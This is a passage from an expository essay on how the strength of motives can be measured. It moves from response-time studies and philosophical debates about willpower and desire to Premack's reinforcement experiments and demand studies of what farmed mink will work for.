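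To test this reasoning, Konovalov and Krajbich gave 61 people 30 choices about money. In the first, which was the same for everyone, they could accept or decline a gamble with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone for whom losses weigh 1.6 times as much as gains should be indifferent, since 1.6 × 7.50 is 12. Forty-four people declined, which on its own shows only that they weighed losses more than 1.6 times as much as gains. The researchers then used all 30 choices to estimate how much losses weighed for each person. Among those who had declined, people who took longer to decide tended to have weights closer to 1.6 (a rank correlation of magnitude 0.43). The correlation was about as large among the 17 who accepted, but with so few people it was not statistically reliable.

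Choices about delayed payments and about sharing money with a stranger gave similar results. In problems where most people chose the same option, how quickly each of them chose it still predicted that person's preferences, as estimated from all their choices, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.84. Another group of people faced the same gambles twice. When they later reversed a choice, they had typically taken 2.36 seconds over it the first time, compared with 1.4 seconds for a choice they repeated. This supports the tug-of-war account, because a close contest between motives should be slow and easy to reverse.

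Response times also depend on how complicated the options are, how much is at stake and how much practice the person has had. Anne may be quicker than Bob at everything. A long pause may also reflect careful thought rather than indifference. Most of the decisions in these experiments took one to three seconds, so the results may not apply to someone who spends months choosing a career.

Response times can nevertheless help to separate strength from noise. Suppose an agent faces two pairs of options and chooses the favourite in each pair 90 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent of cases, the momentary difference in utility has fallen below zero. If the noise is symmetrical, the difference must also exceed twice its average in 10 per cent of cases. These should be the agent's fastest choices of the favourite, and they make up a ninth of those choices (10 of every 90). So the time that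 separates the fastest ninth from the rest is how long the agent takes when the difference is exactly twice the average. If that time is 0.8 seconds for one pair and 1.2 seconds for the other, the average preference is stronger in the first pair, however much noise there is in either.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved the general result behind this example. If the agent chooses the favourite with probability *p*, the time to compare is the one that separates the fastest (1 − *p*) / *p* of those choices from the rest. We don't need to know how much faster the agent becomes as the difference grows, as long as the same difference always takes the same time. The method gives only the order of the two strengths. It would also mislead us if the options in one pair simply took longer to recognise.

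*Time Will Tell* has a weaker test for cases where the noise may be lopsided. We look at the choices the agent makes within one second, then within two seconds, and so on. If one option is ahead at every cut-off, the agent prefers it on average, whatever the shape of the noise. The man who stays in on six evenings out of ten does not pass. He prefers going out so strongly on the other four that he should decide quickly then, so going out will be ahead among his fastest decisions. The test therefore leaves his average preference undecided, whereas his win rate alone would have wrongly suggested that he prefers staying in. The published version of the paper (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) added an application to data and reported that its methods predicted choices with remarkable accuracy.

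### Whether a choice is a preference

All these methods assume that an agent's choices express its preferences. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen challenged the consistency conditions that economists impose on choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite guest declines the last apple in a fruit basket and takes nothing. If there had been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. She may have wanted the apple just as much in both cases, but her choices violate the weak axiom, because she chooses nothing over the apple in one and the apple over nothing in the other.

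A defender can reply that "the last apple" and "an apple when there is other fruit" are different options, so she never contradicts herself. But if we can always redescribe the options, no choice will ever count as inconsistent. To decide which descriptions are legitimate, we need to know what she cares about, and Samuelson wanted to do without such knowledge. The example is less of a problem for comparing motives. Her politeness opposes her appetite only when the apple is the last one, and then politeness wins. When there is also an orange, she can take the apple without being rude, so the two motives don't conflict.

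Daniel Hausman objects that preferences are states of mind while choices are actions, and that what a person chooses also depends on what she believes. A student chooses a degree partly because of where she thinks it will lead, so her choice alone may not be enough to distinguish what she wants from what she believes. People also have preferences among things they cannot choose between, such as which prize to win in a lottery. According to Hausman, most economists never accepted Samuelson's proposal in its radical form. Wade Hands suggests that Samuelson may later have changed his mind.

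Revealed preference still has defenders. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that standard economics does not deal with mental processes, so facts about the mind are no objection to it. Don Ross holds that revealed preferences are real if they help us explain and predict behaviour in ways we otherwise could not. Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh make the more modest claim that economists often have good reasons to ignore what causes a choice, given what they are trying to find out. This is a good defence for forecasting how much tea a town will buy, but it does not help a keeper whose animal has walked past the water to the hay. She needs to know whether the animal was hungry or afraid of something near the water before she decides where to put the bucket.

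## The view that strength is a cause behind behaviour, and the view that it is several things

Many philosophers of action take the strength of a motive to be something in the agent that helps to cause behaviour. On this view, the keeper's animal walked past the water partly because of how strong its motives were. An observer could also record everything an agent did and still be wrong about which of its motives was stronger.

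Holton's *Akrasia* (the Greek word for weakness of will) introduces the subject with a principle that Donald Davidson published in 1970. If an agent wants to do *x* more than *y* and believes it is free to do either, then it will do *x* if it intentionally does one of them. For example, a woman who wants to ring her sister more than she wants to read will ring, provided she thinks she can do either and does one of them on purpose. The principle allows that she might do neither and fall asleep in her chair, and it doesn't apply if she thinks the phone is broken.

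Davidson also held that an agent who judges *x* better than *y* wants *x* more. Together the two principles imply that people never intentionally choose what they judge to be the worse of two options. Yet people seem to do this often. Davidson called it incontinence, which *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* defines as doing one thing intentionally while believing that an alternative is open and would be better, all things considered. One way to resolve the conflict is to give up the link between judging and wanting. A man who orders a fourth drink although he thinks he should go home is then still doing what he most wants. Weakness of will is therefore compatible with the claim that people act on their stronger motive, though successful resistance to temptation is harder to reconcile with it.

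### Strength as a causal power

Suppose the woman picks up her book after telling us that she would much rather ring her sister. A defender of Davidson's principle can reply that her desire to read must have been stronger. If this reply is always available, the principle is empty, because nothing anyone does could count against it. Irving Thalberg, who was sceptical of talk about motivational strength, made this objection in the 1980s. *Dimensions of Desire* adds that decisions often depend on trivial details. If the woman would have rung had the phone been within reach, defining strength by the outcome makes the strength of her desires depend on where she left the phone. It is then hard to see how those desires could have had any stable strength beforehand.

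Alfred Mele holds that strength is a causal power, which behaviour only indicates. As Burdman explains it, a motive is strong to the extent that it helps produce an attempt to do what it is a motive for. Similarly, two engines on a workshop floor can differ in power even when neither is pulling anything. That difference could explain why one car climbs a hill faster than another, but it is not the same thing as climbing faster, since the car with the weaker engine might be faster if it had a lighter load.

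Mele imagines a man whom lightning leaves permanently unable even to try to act. Some of his desires still seem to have been stronger than others at that moment, although he will never act on any of them again. This is a good argument against defining strength by what the agent actually does. It is less effective against the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which the stronger desire is the one the agent is disposed to act on, because we can ask what the man would have done if the lightning had missed him. But a disposition to act on one desire may depend on more than the power of that desire, since something else in the agent might regularly lead him to act on the weaker one.

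*Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy* (Mele, 2013) treats an intentional action as some evidence that the agent was most strongly motivated to do it. Because this evidence can mislead, the claim that agents act on their strongest motive could turn out to be false, so it is not empty. But to discover that it was false, we would need other evidence of strength that outweighed the evidence of the action itself. The best place to look for such evidence is in cases where people resist temptation.

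### Resisting the strongest desire

*How is Willpower Possible?* (Sripada, 2012) describes Sally, who is on a diet and sees a key lime pie on the dessert cart. If she most wants the pie, Davidson's principle implies that she will eat it and will not try to stop herself. If she most wants to keep to her diet, she will do so without needing willpower. There seems to be no situation in which willpower is both necessary and possible. This puzzle arises only for resisting a desire while it is the strongest, not for planning ahead. In one of Mele's examples, someone who expects to be tempted to leave work early on Friday emails his friends on Wednesday that he won't be at the pub, knowing that they will tease him if he turns up. On Wednesday, sending the email may well be what he most wants to do.

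In *Frog and Toad Lose Control*, Smith and Kennett (2009, first published 1996) discuss two characters from a children's story who cannot stop eating cookies. Smith and Kennett argue that self-control at the moment of temptation is never an action. Frog and Toad may find themselves picturing the cookies as lumps of fat, which weakens their desire before they act on it. Such thoughts can come from habit or earlier training, so no desire has to cause them. Sripada objects that willpower feels like something we do. People give themselves orders and feel the effort of resisting, and they can usually tell active thinking, such as mental arithmetic, from daydreaming.

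Mele thinks that self-control can be an action, and that Smith and Kennett relied on a faulty version of Davidson's principle. They assumed that when people do something intentionally, they want to do it more than anything else they believe they can do. If Ann pedals an exercise bike while reading an email and listening to the radio, she would then have to want to do each of these more than the other two. Mele requires only that whenever people act intentionally, they are doing or attempting what they are most motivated to do, so they can do other things at the same time.

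This allows for a case like Ian's. He is watching golf on television when he thinks he should be painting the shed, and he orders himself to get up. He can give the order while watching, so his wish to give it competes with any wish not to give it, rather than directly with his wish to watch. Any wish not to give the order may be weak because he is hardly thinking about it. The order then changes his desires so that he wants to paint more than he wants to watch, and so he goes out to paint.

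Sripada thinks that people can use willpower to resist their strongest desire. In his example, Mike has been terrified of dogs since a Labrador bit him as a child. At dinner with his boss, a Labrador paws at his legs. For several minutes his strongest desire is to run, but he uses willpower to stay on the sofa and never starts to get up. Sripada explains this by dividing the mind into an emotional system, which produces the desire to run, and a deliberative system, which produces desires from practical reasoning. Only the deliberative system can use willpower, and only its desires determine whether Mike tries to use it. His wish to impress his boss can therefore set off a process that suppresses the stronger desire.

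Mele can also explain how someone resists before starting to give in. A driver who is about to turn left, and whose strongest desire is to do so, can still hold back if a dog runs into the road. Mele suggests that telling oneself to stop could work just as quickly. Mele and Sripada disagree about what Mike's effort does to his desires. Suppose his desire to run has a strength of 10 and his desire to stay has a strength of 6. On Mele's account, if Mike resists successfully, he changes these strengths so that his desire to stay becomes stronger than his desire to run. On Sripada's account, they can remain at 10 and 6 for as long as he sits there, because willpower can stop a desire from producing action without weakening it.

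Sripada argues that even if a desire can call on willpower, that willpower is not part of the desire's strength. Counting it would be like crediting a forklift driver's desire with the power to lift a heavy load, when the desire makes him press the button and the machine does the lifting. Sripada also imagines that Sally resists the pie on Monday and gives in on Tuesday, when her desires are exactly as strong but someone has slipped her a pill that weakens her self-control. If willpower were part of the strength of her desire to diet, that desire would be weaker on Tuesday, even though it moves her to try just as hard. This is a convincing reason to distinguish willpower from the strength of a desire. An observer who counts how often Sally refuses dessert is therefore measuring her self-control as well as her motives.

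It is harder to establish whether anyone actually resists a desire that remains the strongest. Sripada's evidence comes from exposure therapy, in which patients confront what they fear. Paul is so afraid of heights that he once turned down his dream job because the only way up to the office was a glass lift. After a dozen sessions, he climbs down the fire escape of a tall building in a harness. During such sessions he often rates his distress above 80 on a scale of 0 to 100. Sripada infers from these ratings, Paul's history and the extreme nature of the task that Paul's strongest desire throughout is to withdraw.

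Mele replies that a man who can now climb down a fire escape has clearly changed since he refused the lift. Distress is also different from motivation, particularly in patients whose therapists have taught them not to take a racing heart as a sign of danger. Paul's motivation to take the next step might be 51 and his motivation to stop 49, or the other way round. He would take the step in either case, and we cannot tell from his distress ratings which is true. Mele thinks nobody has yet found good evidence that people resist a desire that stays strongest for minutes at a time, but he does not conclude that Sripada is wrong. He allows that the processes leading from desire to action might be biased, so that people sometimes act on a weaker desire.

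Mele has a better argument against the particular way Sripada divides the mind. In his example, a boy called Bruce agrees to help some other Cub Scouts break into a house, although he judges that he shouldn't. He masters his fear and picks the lock. Bruce seems to be using willpower against his own judgment, which should not happen if only the deliberative system can use willpower. Sripada could perhaps give up this restriction and still maintain that people sometimes act on the weaker desire.

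Researchers disagree about whether people can overcome their strongest desire at the moment they have it. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible? (2020)* uses computational models and evidence from neuroscience to argue that they can't. *Will-powered (2022)* reports experiments on ordinary judgments and concludes that whether people see self-control in someone depends on whether that person resists a present temptation. But people may credit someone with self-control without having any view about which of that person's desires is stronger.

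We might ask the person resisting a desire how strong it is. Mele imagines Abe, who daydreams about the beach while working in his yard and tells a neighbour that he is more strongly motivated to leave than to keep working. Abe cannot directly observe the causal power of his desires, so his report must rest on something else, perhaps how intensely he feels them. Mele cites a study by Hofmann and colleagues (2012) in which people rated their everyday desires. They acted on only 71 per cent of the desires they rated "irresistible" and made no effort to resist, and when they did try to resist such desires, they succeeded 74 per cent of the time. Sripada could take the 74 per cent as a sign of how effective willpower is. The 71 per cent is a better reason to distrust the ratings, because nobody was resisting those desires, although some people may have lacked the opportunity to act.

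### Two values in place of one

Everyone in this dispute assumes that one of two conflicting desires is the stronger, or that they are equally strong. Joshua Gert's *Breaking the Law of Desire* (2005) gives a formal reason to doubt this. Gert suggests that we may need two values to describe a desire's capacity to motivate, neither of which is its strength. This objection does not depend on strengths being vague or hard to discover.

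Here is one way this could work. Let a desire's "push" be how much resistance it can overcome, and its "hold" be how much push another desire needs to overcome it. A woman wants to help at a food bank on Saturday and also wants to rest at home:

| Desire | Push | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| To help | 8 | 2 |
| To rest | 4 | 6 |

The desire to help can prevail, because its push of 8 exceeds the other's hold of 6. The desire to rest can also prevail, because its push of 4 exceeds the other's hold of 2. Since either can prevail, neither is stronger. They aren't equally strong either, because then any small addition to one should make it prevail. If the push and hold of the desire to help rise to 9 and 3, she could still do either. If each desire's push always equalled its hold, a single number would be enough to measure its strength, and the desire with the larger number would always prevail.

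Suppose she helps on six Saturdays out of ten. The logistic formula for choice frequencies would make her desire to help slightly stronger than her desire to rest. In this example, however, the two values determine only what she can do, so the six Saturdays do not show that either desire is stronger. An experimenter could try to distinguish the two explanations by gradually making the food bank more attractive. If the logistic formula is right, the share of Saturdays she spends there should rise steadily. If the two-value description is right, that share need not change until the hold of her desire to help reaches 4, after which she will always help.

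### Desires that fail to motivate

A strong desire might also motivate only weakly. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, argues against "proportionalism", the view that desires always motivate in proportion to their strength. One case is a severely depressed man who wanted to go to his son's wedding. He underwent electroshock therapy to prepare for it, though he had always hated the idea of the treatment. On the day, he could not get out of bed, and he said that it broke his heart. Mariqueo-Russell concludes that the man's depression weakened his motivation but left his desire intact.

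One could reply that he had an even stronger aversion to going. But depressed people who cannot get up usually report a lack of motivation, not an aversion to getting up, so Mariqueo-Russell's explanation is simpler. The case does not refute Davidson's principle, because the man may not have believed that he was free to go, and lying in bed may not have been intentional. His behaviour also gave some sign of how much he wanted to be there, since he had accepted a treatment he dreaded in order to go. An observer would have ranked his desire high if they measured it by what he was willing to endure, but low if they looked only at whether he went.

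Self-sacrifice raises a similar question. Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied. Mark Overvold objected that this view makes voluntary self-sacrifice impossible if people always act on their strongest desires. Mariqueo-Russell replies that people sometimes act on weaker desires. Someone who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution may feel that she would much rather be in the park. On this account, she does want to be in the park more, but her weaker desire to help motivates her out of proportion to its strength.

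This example is less persuasive than the wedding. Her feeling that she is giving up what she wants more could reflect only how intensely she feels her wish to be in the park. She may also be moved by a strong aversion to falling short morally, as Neil Sinhababu has suggested of such cases. Mariqueo-Russell replies that she would then feel relieved after doing her duty, and that people seldom feel such relief. But many people do seem relieved when a dull duty is over.

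### Learning and attention

If the strength of a desire is separate from motivation, we need to know what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who desires the welfare of a child named Cecilia. This person is more willing to act for her when wide awake than when sleepy, and to help her now than in a month, but does not seem to care about her any less when tired. If strength is something other than action, the desire can stay the same while its effects change.

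Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that to desire something is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it helps to produce the brain signals that drive reward-based learning. On their view, the stronger the desire, the larger the reward. If a teacher's praise encourages a pupil to repeat what she has just done more than a sweet does, this is some evidence that she desires the praise more. The evidence is imperfect because what people learn from a reward also depends on how much they expected it.

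The theory has the odd consequence that a creature could want sunny days without ever being pleased by the sun or doing anything to find it, provided that it learned in the right way. Burdman adds that the theory seems to imply that nobody ever consciously experiences a desire. *On Strength of Desires* argues that reward-based learning can take place without any desire, citing experiments in which researchers make a reward less valuable after training. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing after the experimenter has made the food repellent, it is probably acting from habit and not because it wants the food. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that the rat wanted the food while it was learning, and that the habit has outlasted the desire.

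The abstract defends a theory based on attention. T. M. Scanlon had proposed that a person desires something if the thought of it keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, drawing her attention to reasons for having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that desires direct attention more widely than this. A football fan who wants her team to win also notices any news of the match and anyone talking about it. The abstract's version can account for this because it defines a desire's strength as its power to influence attention in general.

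Its main argument against the causal view is that a strong desire can lack power over action, for example because of a belief or repression. But a defender can reply, as Mele's struck man shows, that a desire may have a power that something prevents it from exercising. Desires that no action could satisfy are more of a problem. A mathematician may badly want a theorem to be true but cannot make it true. Mele deals with such cases by limiting his account to desires to do something, so it does not cover everything people want.

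Attention is also an unreliable guide to what governs a person's life. The love of life, one of Hume's calm but strong desires, rarely occupies most people's attention. If its strength were its power over attention, it would apparently be weaker than the wish for a new phone that someone has been reading about all week. A defender of the attention view could reply that a threat to that person's life would immediately capture their attention, so the desire had this power all along. But Mele defends the causal view in the same way, so the reply gives us no reason to prefer attention to action.

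### Several kinds of strength

Burdman accepts most of this variety. On the pluralist view, a desire can be strong in how it feels, how it values its object (which includes its power to shape learning), how it motivates, how long it persists and how often it recurs. Which of these we should use depends on why we are asking, and no single one is what strength really is.

Persistence and recurrence are features of standing desires, not of single episodes of wanting. A pregnant woman who suddenly craves strawberries may have a powerful desire that never returns. Renata, a teenage guitarist, thinks about buying an electric guitar several times a day. She compares models, imagines how people will react and finds it hard to think about anything else. Burdman argues that her desire is strong because it recurs often, whatever it is like on each occasion. A desire can even recur constantly without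 motivating any action, as when someone longs for a war to end and keeps thinking about it, but believes she cannot influence it.

Burdman's main example is addiction. People with addictions can typically resist any particular craving, and cravings don't always feel intense. They are so hard to live with because they keep coming back. Suppose a woman has a 95 per cent chance of resisting each craving, independently of the others. If she has one craving a day, her chance of giving in on a given day is 5 per cent. If she has 20, her chance of resisting them all is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36 per cent, so she will take the drug on nearly two days out of three. In both cases she resists 95 per cent of her cravings on average, so someone who compared her motives only by that percentage would miss the difference between an occasional lapse and regular drug use.

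Burdman also describes Renata because one could object that addiction is closer to obsession than to ordinary desire. A more general objection is that pluralism leaves us without a clear concept of strength, especially since Burdman allows that there may be more dimensions. Burdman replies that desires may be complicated, and compares them with emotions, which many theorists now regard as combinations of feeling, evaluation and motivation. The ordinary concept of strength would then be somewhat ambiguous.

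This reply shows that desires differ in several ways, but not that all of these are kinds of strength. Davidson's principle, for example, is plausible only for motivational strength, since nobody would expect a person always to act on the desire that recurs most often. A pluralist therefore has to say which kind of strength is meant whenever one desire is called stronger than another. Some questionnaires in addiction research instead combine the frequency and intensity of cravings into one score. The weight given to each answer then determines whether a patient with many mild cravings scores higher than one with a few severe ones. On the pluralist view, the right weights depend on what the researcher wants to find out.

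## Does the activity that takes most time serve the strongest motive?

A researcher who has to choose one kind of strength to measure may well choose share of time, since recording it takes only a clock. She still needs a reason to think that the activities an animal spends longer on matter more to it. David Premack offered one. If a rat values running more than drinking, it should drink more than usual when drinking is the only way to unlock a running wheel, but it should not run more than usual to get water. Psychologists would say that running reinforces drinking. If the time an animal freely spends on two activities predicts which will reinforce the other, those times are evidence about its motives as well as a record of how it spent its day.

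### Eating in order to play

Premack (1959), in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, proposed that one activity will reinforce another if and only if the animal does the first at a higher rate than the second when both are unrestricted. Food has no special status under this rule. A hungry rat presses a bar for food because it eats at a higher rate than it presses, and an animal that does some other activity at a higher rate than it eats should eat to get the chance to do that activity.

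Premack placed each of 33 first-grade children between a pinball machine and a dispenser that supplied a new piece of chocolate whenever the child ate the last one. For 15 minutes they could do as they liked, and 61 per cent played pinball more times than they ate a chocolate. A few days later, Premack made one activity depend on the other. Some of the children who had played more now had to eat a chocolate before each play, and they ate an average of 25.5 more pieces than in the first session. One child ate 81 more, but the median increase was still 19. Players who could play freely but had to play to get chocolate ate only 5 more. Premack called the other children eaters. Eaters who had to play for each chocolate made 9.4 more plays on average, compared with 2 more for those who could eat freely.

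Premack's later essay *Reward and Punishment versus Freedom* treats time as the common unit for all activities, as Baum does. By that standard, the experiment with the children is weak evidence for time as a measure of a motive's strength, because it compared the number of plays with the number of chocolates eaten. A child who played 20 times and ate 15 chocolates counted as a player even if eating took longer than playing.

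Premack timed how long rats spent running and drinking. When they had plenty of food and water, all of them spent longer running. When they had to lick a drinking tube for a certain period to unlock the running wheel, they drank three or four times as much as before. Their drinking fell back to its old level when licking no longer unlocked the wheel. When Premack made rats thirsty, they spent longer drinking than running, and they then ran more in order to drink. In these experiments, the time rats spent on each activity changed with their motives and correctly predicted which activity would work as a reward for the other.

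With his student James Terhune, Premack gave mildly thirsty rats repeated ten-second opportunities to drink, run or press a lever. The rats used the opportunity to drink most often and the opportunity to press least often. They pressed more when pressing started a motor that forced them to run, and drank less when drinking started it. So whether running acted as a reward or a punishment depended on whether the rats were more or less likely to run than to do the activity that started the motor. Premack concluded that two activities an animal is equally likely to do are worth the same as rewards, whether hunger, sweetness or the weather has made them likely. But the rule only ranks activities. Premack admitted in 1959 that it could not predict how much more of an activity an animal would do.

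### Drinking in order to run

Whether Premack's rule holds depends on how much of one activity a given amount of the other earns. Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967), in *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement*, gave students a wheel to turn by hand and a bar to press. Nearly all of them spent more time on the wheel. The experimenters then locked the wheel, and each press of the bar unlocked it for ten seconds. Of the 18 students who had pressed the bar least, 14 now pressed it more. Of the 18 who had pressed it most, only 7 increased their pressing, although they too had spent longer on the wheel. For these students, the usual amount of pressing already earned about as much turning as they wanted.

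In another experiment, students had to turn the wheel ten times for each press of the bar. Of these students, 21 had previously spent more time on the wheel than on the bar, but their usual amount of turning would no longer earn their usual number of presses. By Premack's rule, they had no reason to turn the wheel more, but 16 of them did, and the median number of eighth-turns rose from 323 to 695. When the experimenters forbade other students to touch the bar, all eight who met the same conditions turned the wheel less, so the increase did not come from having nothing else to do. The students are unlikely to have had a strong motive to press a metal bar. Apparently they worked for it because they would otherwise have pressed it less than usual.

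In 1974 William Timberlake and James Allison called this condition response deprivation. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, express it as an inequality:

*I* / *C* > *O*₁ / *O*₂

Here *I* is how much of one activity the animal must do to earn an amount *C* of another. When both are free, the animal does an amount *O*₁ of the required activity and *O*₂ of the other. If the inequality holds, the animal should do more of the required activity.

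An animal might drink for 30 minutes and run for 10 in a session when both are freely available. If we then require six minutes of drinking for each minute of running, *I* / *C* is 6 and *O*₁ / *O*₂ is 30 / 10, or 3, so the inequality holds. Drinking for the usual 30 minutes would earn the animal only 5 minutes of running, and running for the usual 10 minutes would require an hour of drinking. Any compromise between the two means drinking for longer than usual, so the animal will drink more in order to run, even though it spends three times as long drinking when both are freely available.

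We can also make the animal run more in order to drink. If it must run for one minute for each minute of drinking, *I* / *C* is 1 and *O*₁ / *O*₂ is 10 / 30, or a third. Its usual running would earn only 10 of its usual 30 minutes of drinking. But if each minute of running earns three minutes of drinking, it has no reason to change what it does. Premack's rule worked because he usually demanded equal amounts of the two activities, which makes *I* / *C* equal to 1. The inequality then holds whenever *O*₂ is larger than *O*₁, that is, whenever the animal freely does more of the activity it has to earn.

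Timberlake and Wozny (1979), in *Reversibility of reinforcement between eating and running by schedule changes*, tested whether hungry rats would run more to get food and eat more to get access to a running wheel. A rat that kept the required activity at its usual level would get only a third of its usual amount of the other. The rats increased the required activity in both cases, and by more than when the researchers merely gave them less of the other activity without making them earn it. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe a similar result from a school, where children who coloured much more than they did arithmetic coloured even more to get access to the arithmetic.

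Despite these results, the time an agent spends on an activity when free to choose may still be related to motivation. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan still treat it as an estimate of how strongly the situation motivates that activity. But Premack's evidence for the link was that the longer activity reinforces the shorter one, and under suitable conditions the shorter activity reinforces the longer one just as well.

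How much an animal will do to restore an activity to its usual level may be more informative. Suppose two animals each drink for 30 minutes and run for 10 when both activities are free, and we then require six minutes of drinking for each minute of running. One settles at 54 minutes of drinking and 9 of running, and the other at 36 and 6. The first drinks for 24 extra minutes and loses only one minute of running, while the second drinks for 6 extra minutes and loses four minutes of running. The first animal seems to care more about running, although both ran for the same time when the activities were free.

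### From time to price

Species also differ in how long they need to do the same thing. Premack points out that plant-eaters feed almost continually on poor food, whereas carnivores gorge and may not eat again for a long while. A cow that grazes for eight hours is not obviously hungrier than a lion that eats for one. Ranking activities by time would be a serious mistake when designing a cage if the animal badly needed something that took only a few minutes a day.

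Scientists who study animal welfare therefore began to measure how hard an animal will work for a resource. In 1983 the biologist Marian Dawkins applied consumer demand theory, which economists use to study what people buy, to the needs of battery hens. Effort takes the place of price, as it did for the turkeys at their weighted door, and the experimenter records how much the animal uses a resource as the effort required increases.

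The best-known result is the elasticity of demand, the proportional fall in use for a given proportional rise in price. People keep buying rice when it becomes more expensive, but they put off buying a car. If we double the weight on two doors and an animal's daily visits fall from 20 to 18 behind one and from 20 to 5 behind the other, its demand for whatever is behind the first door is much less elastic. On a graph with logarithmic axes, elasticity is the slope of the line, here about 0.15 for the first door and 2 for the second (ignoring the minus sign). An animal that keeps up its visits as the door gets heavier presumably has a strong motive for them.

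In *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough list other measures. The reservation price is the most effort an animal will make to reach a resource. The consumer surplus is the difference between the effort it would have made for its visits and the effort it actually makes. If an animal would push 5 kilograms for its first visit of the day, 3 for its second and 1 for its third, but the door requires a push of only 1 kilogram, it makes all three visits and has a surplus of 4 + 2 + 0, or 6 kilograms. When access takes no effort, the surplus is the whole area under the demand curve. Unlike elasticity, the surplus depends on how much the animal uses a resource as well as on how its use changes with the effort required.

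### What mink will pay to swim

In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) asked whether farmed mink miss doing what wild mink do. Farmers usually keep them in wire cages under a metre long, with a nest box, food and drinking water. Wild mink hunt along riverbanks and dive for prey. Some people infer from this difference that farmed mink must be frustrated, and others infer from their good health and breeding that they have adapted to captivity.

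In the manuscript *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, researchers gave eight male and eight female mink an ordinary farm cage each, with doors leading to seven other compartments. One compartment led to a pool 1.5 metres long and half a metre wide, with 20 centimetres of water. Each of the others contained a raised platform, a second nest of hay, toys to chew, a plastic tunnel, novel objects such as traffic cones that the researchers changed daily, or nothing. The empty compartment showed how hard the mink would work just for more room. Food was free in the home cage. Every week the researchers changed the weight on the doors, from nothing to over a kilogram, and they recorded each mink's visits around the clock.

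The pool came first on every measure. The mink spent the most total effort on it and pushed the heaviest weight to reach it, and it had the largest consumer surplus and the least elastic demand. The hay nest came second in total effort. Science News' *Consumer survey* reported that, over the experiment, the mink pushed 17 per cent more weight for the pool than for the nest.

Swimming would rank near the bottom of a mink's activities by time spent. *To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) reviews two studies in which mink with free access to a water bath were in or around it in only 1.4 per cent of observations. If that rate held all day, it would come to about 20 minutes, and the mink spent much of that time exploring the bath or dipping their heads in. In another study, mink were swimming in less than 1 per cent of observations. These were not the mink that pushed the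 doors, and individuals differed a great deal. In one of the studies, 14 of 40 animals never entered the water. Still, mink will lift a kilogram to swim, so it would be strange to conclude that they have hardly any motive to do it.

To check the ranking without relying on effort, Mason and colleagues shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by about 34 per cent when the mink lost the pool and by 50 per cent when they lost food. It did not rise when they lost the hay nest or the empty compartment, which suggests that a locked door alone did not cause the stress. Mason and colleagues report that the rises for food and the pool did not differ significantly, but their test statistic (2.47, with 14 animals) would normally count as significant. The safer conclusion is that losing the pool was stressful,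 though perhaps less so than losing food.

Later results are mixed. Vinke and colleagues cite a study by Korhonen and others in which stress hormones rose after the pool was closed and were highest in the second week. They also cite one by Warburton and Mason in which the mink scrabbled to get in but their hormones did not rise significantly. Cortisol may also have risen because mink like to drink from the bath and drank less without it. *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* finds that demand experiments consistently show that mink highly value swimming water, but that the research as a whole is inconsistent. Ranking resources by how hard mink will work for them therefore gives stable results, but other signs of motivation only partly confirm the ranking.

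### What else the price depends on

An animal will work less for a resource if it can get the same benefit elsewhere. A mink can drink and explore at a pool as well as swim, so working hard to reach one does not by itself establish a motive to swim. In an earlier experiment, the researchers put out a bowl of water that was easy to drink from and required no work to reach, and the mink still worked to reach the pool. Vinke and colleagues also describe experiments by Hansen and Jensen in which mink pressed a lever between 5 and 60 times for access to a bath or a running wheel. When one required more presses, the mink did not use the other more, even if it required none, so running was apparently not a substitute for swimming.

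The mink's demand for the wheel and for the bath was equally elastic, but they needed more visits to the wheel before they had had enough. Elasticity doesn't reflect this difference because it measures proportional change. If doubling the effort each visit takes cuts visits to one place from 100 to 50 and to another from 2 to 1, the elasticities are the same. Houston (1997), Kirkden (1999) and others calculated consumer surplus instead, which would be much larger for the place with 100 visits.

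But consumer surplus brings back part of the problem with time. Cooper and Mason report the criticism that it may overrate things an animal uses heavily when they are cheap, compared with things it needs only briefly. An invented example shows how:

| Weight on the door | Visits to pool | Visits to toys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area under the curve is 25.5 for the pool and 40 for the toys. The toys have the larger area even though the animal gives them up as soon as the door weighs 2 and hardly reduces its visits to the pool. The result also depends on the heaviest door tested. If visits to the pool kept falling by one for each extra unit of weight, the full area for the pool would be 50, which is larger than the area for the toys, but an experimenter who stopped at a weight of 3 could not know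 this.

An animal's choices also depend on how much time and energy it has, which together act as its income. Suppose a hen is free for eight hours a day and spends three of them feeding and one scratching in litter. If her keeper lets her out for only four hours, and she still feeds for three but scratches for just ten minutes, she has protected feeding by cutting back on scratching, though neither activity has become harder. Economists measure this response by the income elasticity of demand, the proportional change in use for a given proportional change in income. It is hard to separate the effect of making a resource harder to reach from the effect of reducing income, since a heavier door to the food leaves the hen with less energy for everything else. A given weight is also harder for a small female mink to push than for a large male, so we cannot infer that he wants to swim more if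 he pushes a heavier door. The turkey experiment avoided this problem by setting the load as a share of each hen's body weight.

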